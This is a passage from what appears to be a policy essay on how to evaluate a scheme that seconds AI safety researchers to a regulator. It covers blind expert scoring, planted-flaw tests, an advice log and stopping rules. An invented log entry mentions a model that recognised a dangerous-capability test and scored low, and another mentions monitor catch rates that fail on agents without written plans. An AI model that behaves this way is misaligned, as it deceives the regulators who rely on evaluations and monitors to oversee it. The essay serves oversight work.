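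The least disruptive test is to have outside experts score out of 100 the information requests that the regulator wrote before and after the link began, without telling them the dates. Some experts will guess the dates anyway, because a request that mentions a particular incident must have been written after it.

The regulator's work may also improve for other reasons, so the evaluator needs a comparison. Suppose the average mark for requests about safety rises from 50 to 66, while the average for requests about copyright, on which no researcher advised, rises from 52 to 58. The link would account for at most about ten of the 16 points, assuming the marks for both kinds of request would otherwise have risen at the same rate.

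### A plan for ten seconded researchers

Suppose a regulator with forty technical staff borrows ten AI safety researchers for two years. At €150,000 a year each, they cost €3 million. The funder could set aside a tenth of that, €300,000, for an evaluation. The figures in the plan are illustrative, and a real regulator would need to adjust them.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Six months before | The regulator and the funder fix the aims, and an audit body appoints the evaluator |
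| Three months before | Staff take the first planted-error test, and the evaluator collects past documents |
| Start | Five researchers arrive to work on half of the topics |
| Month 6 | The other five arrive, and the evaluator checks the log of advice |
| Month 12 | Staff take a second test, and the regulator decides whether to change the scheme |
| Month 18 | The evaluator traces four decisions |
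| Month 24 | Staff take a third test, and the researchers leave |
| Month 36 | The evaluator checks again whether the advice was correct, and staff take a last test alone |

The main aim should be specific enough that the link could clearly fail to meet it. For example: "By month 12, officials working with a researcher find at least two more of the nine planted flaws than officials working alone, with no more than one extra false alarm." An aim like "better-informed regulation" is too vague to test. A second aim might be that nine out of ten technical answers arrive before the decision they concern. The regulator should lodge the aims with the audit body so that nobody can rewrite them after seeing the results.

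The scheme should choose by lot whether the first five researchers work on hacking and monitoring or on biological risks and manipulation. The other two topics wait six months for researchers and serve as the comparison until then. With only two groups of topics, any difference between them could still be due to chance.

Evaluators need to collect a baseline early. Soares reports that Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI expects the first three to six months of EU enforcement to set the tone for years. If she is right, an evaluator who arrives in the second year will have missed the most important period. It is already too late to collect a baseline from before the AI Office's first requests, but New York's new enforcement unit could still collect one before its first case.

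### The log of advice

The most valuable record would be a log in which the official writes down what she intends to do *before* she hears the researcher's advice. This takes her two minutes. It gives the evaluator a rough idea of what would have happened without the scheme, and nobody can reconstruct it a year later. Four invented entries show how it works:

| Question | Official's first view | Advice | What happened | Later check |
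|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the monitor's 95% catch rate sound? | Accept it | Ask about cases without written plans | Adopted | Correct: the rate there was 60% |
| Is a two-hour hacking test enough? | Demand a longer one | Demand a longer one | Official acted sooner | Correct |
| Must the developer retest after an update? | No | Yes | Rejected: no legal power | Unresolved |
| Is a low score on a dangerous skill reliable? | Doubtful | Yes | Inquiry dropped | Wrong: the model had recognised the test |

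The last entry is the most damaging, though a count of adopted advice would record it as a success.

Suppose the log has 150 entries after a year, and the official's final decision differed from her first view in 24 of them, or 16%. She might have changed her mind about some of these anyway as she read further. If officials changed their minds on 6% of the questions assigned to the ordinary route by coin toss, the scheme's estimated effect is about ten percentage points, or 15 decisions.

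When the evaluator traces a decision in detail, she can add a score from *Quality of Evidence Rubrics 2.0* (2023), which has a five-point scale for how well evidence rules out rival explanations. The lowest score means the evidence shows that another intervention was the cause.

The evaluator should interview every official who rejected an important piece of advice, within a month if possible. These officials know more about what is going wrong than satisfied officials, who are easy to find. The advice may have come too late, the law may not have allowed it, or the official may have thought it was mistaken, and each problem needs a different remedy. The regulator should agree to the interviews before the scheme starts, so that the evaluator does not end up with a vague written statement, as the World Bank's evaluators did.

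After a year, two outside experts with no ties to the developers would mark each important piece of advice, without knowing who gave it or whether the regulator followed it. They would mark it once for whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time and once for whether it turned out to be right, because a good adviser will sometimes be unlucky. Researchers could make this easier by giving probabilities. Of 20 claims they made with 80% confidence, about 16 should prove correct.

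The experts should check rejected advice too. If 85% of the accepted advice proves correct but only 40% of the rejected advice does, officials are good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If the figures are equal, officials are accepting advice for some reason other than its quality.

When a researcher warns of a flaw, the regulator investigates and learns whether she was right, but when she says that a model is safe, the regulator closes the file and rarely returns to it. The evaluator should therefore pick some of these closed files at random and pay for a new test of each model. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened complaint and whistleblower tools, and these could also reveal some missed problems.

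### Harm, access and rules for stopping

The evaluator should look for harm as actively as for benefits. She could record how many decisions the researchers delayed, how often officials followed wrong advice, and any leak of a developer's information. She should also ask the researchers' home employers what work stopped while they were away. A less obvious harm is that officials come to depend on researchers who are about to leave. The planted-error tests would reveal this if officials working alone found four flaws at the start and only two at month 24.

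The evaluation works only if the evaluator can read the files. She needs clearance, a confidentiality agreement and a written right to see every draft and log entry. She should have no recent income from the scheme, its funder or an AI developer, and should not accept any for a year afterwards. The regulator could have thirty days to remove secrets from her report, but no power to change its conclusions. If they disagree about what counts as a secret, the audit body should decide.

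The regulator should also settle in advance what would make it change or end the scheme:

- Fewer than forty questions by month 6: move the researchers to busier teams.
- Less than one extra flaw found with a researcher's help at month 12: change how the researchers work with officials, and test again at month 18.
- No benefit at month 18 in the tests, the log or the traced decisions: end the scheme early.
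- A researcher passes a developer's confidential information to an outsider: suspend her at once, and suspend the scheme if the rules made this easy.
- A random retest shows that officials relied on wrong advice about a serious danger: require a second expert for every such question until the cause is clear.

A small office's results will vary by luck, so a single disappointing test should lead to changing the scheme rather than closing it. The evaluator should report whether the scheme has crossed a threshold. The head of the regulator can still override the threshold rule, but she should have to explain why in writing. Otherwise the scheme's supporters will find a reason to carry on.

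### What the plan would still miss

Hindsight can distort even a careful evaluation. After a model causes a serious incident, officials will remember having doubted it, and outside experts will find the warning signs obvious. Log entries that officials made before the incident protect against this. However, the log does not record an informal conversation that changed how somebody thinks about monitoring, so the evaluation will probably undervalue conceptual use.

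Bias from officials' courtesy is harder to prevent. An official who has shared an office with a researcher for a year may exaggerate how little she knew before the advice, even in the log. Researchers may also offer advice that nobody needs if they know someone is counting entries. The planted-error tests are the best protection, since an official can't find more flaws out of politeness. But these tests measure performance in an exercise, and a regulator that does well in them may still give way to a powerful company in a real case.

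Secrecy limits what anyone else can learn from the results. With only four traced decisions, a reader who follows the industry could guess which companies were involved, so the public report may have to be vague about the most interesting evidence. A second cleared evaluator could independently judge a sample of the cases, and the report could include how often the two agreed, though the public would still have to trust them both.

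Another regulator might not get the same result. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group warns that findings from process tracing do not generalise well on their own, and recommends tracing two or more cases and comparing them. If regulators in Brussels and New York used the same kind of log and the same files with planted errors, they could learn from each other without sharing any company's secrets.

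AI may also change faster than the evaluation can adapt. A test built around agents' written plans would become obsolete if developers stopped making agents write them. Officials might get AI tools that find most planted flaws in minutes, so a researcher who was very useful in month 3 could add little by month 24. The comparison group should always have the best tools available to officials. The evaluator could keep one old file in every test and add two new ones each time. If outside experts who have never worked with the regulator also took each test, the evaluator could use their scores to tell whether the files had become harder or the officials had become better.
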